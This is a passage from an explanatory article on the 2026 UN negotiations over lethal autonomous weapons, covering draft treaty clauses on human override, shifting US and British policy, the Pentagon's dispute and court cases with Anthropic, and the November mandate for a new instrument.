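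The deactivation clause probably survived, but the evidence is indirect. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the measures in the draft that states should keep. The organisation's later account of the deletions is detailed and critical, and it does not list this clause among them. This does not establish the clause's final wording. If the clause still offers a choice between an override and a self-neutralising mechanism, the gap that "and/or" left in December remains.

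The report also kept some of the limits that substitute for simplicity. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record on the last evening how it interpreted a paragraph about mission parameters. It said that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself, and that references to control do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Governments can therefore support the same paragraph while planning very different weapons.

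The final text is stricter than American policy in one respect. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon "is capable of", and the chair recorded that the GGE had considered definitions based on the system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A drone with a mode for choosing its own targets therefore counts even if its owner promises never to use that mode. The Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon partly by whether it is "intended to function" autonomously.

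EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a drawback of this definition, which covers any "combination" of weapons and components that operate together. In a network, different sensors may find the target on different days, so people may not be able to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Engineers would also struggle to test it, because they cannot work through a list of combinations that keeps changing.

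### Changes in American and British policy

In Geneva the United States opposed the words "traceable" and "reliable", although both are among the Pentagon's 2020 principles. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the American delegate wanted to reserve "must" for existing legal duties, and a government can change its own policy much more easily than an international text. The United States began rewriting its policy in 2026.

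In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department, in an AI strategy memorandum, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. The memorandum did not replace Directive 3000.09, but in June President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, 凤凰网 reports. The government had not published a new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 version, including its reliance on human judgement, resemble what the two delegations removed from the UN text, so the update will show whether the United States objected to those safeguards or only to having them in an international document.

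The contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Varella recounts that the Pentagon pressed the company to change its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran.

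Amodei's argument is about reliability, and it is related to the case for simplicity. A general-purpose model that can write software and discuss law is far more complex than a pressure switch, and no one can test more than a tiny share of what it might do. But he was describing the models of early 2026, and models have improved quickly since. His objection would also be weaker if a military set limits on time, area and ammunition that the model could not change.

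The government argues that the military should be free to use a product it has bought for any lawful purpose, without asking the supplier's permission. In court it also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is similar to the problem with Starlink. A company that can change or withdraw software inside a weapon holds a kind of override, which it might use in the middle of a battle. The military could reduce that danger by running the model on its own computers and controlling every update, but that would not settle who decides what the model may do.

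Two courts ruled differently on parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one and accepted the security argument, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

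OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first designation. According to Varella, the agreement reportedly rules out using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much the agreement prevents depends on that policy, which the Pentagon is rewriting.

Britain may also be loosening its requirements. Its 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the British military was looking at allowing lethal strikes without human approval. Dropping approval for each strike would not necessarily remove the human override, because an operator could still watch the weapon and stop it. However, an enemy could block the override, as it could block approval, by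 jamming the operator's link to the weapon.

### The November mandate

In October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the parties to the CCW to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

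Such a vote does not bind the CCW, which decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. At the Review Conference in Geneva the next month, nearly 100 countries pressed for a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that the final talks ran past 4 a.m.

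The compromise of 21 November gives the GGE two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal status. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. The result in 2028 could be a binding protocol, like the one on landmines, or a non-binding declaration.

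Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu has a point, because the GGE had never before had a mandate to produce an instrument. But Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye says the GGE's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

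The GGE can use the two years to restore what it lost in September. It could require both an override and a timer on any weapon that searches for more than a few minutes, starting at the design stage. Governments that want this could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would probably be stricter, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the 1997 treaty and would have even less reason to join this one.
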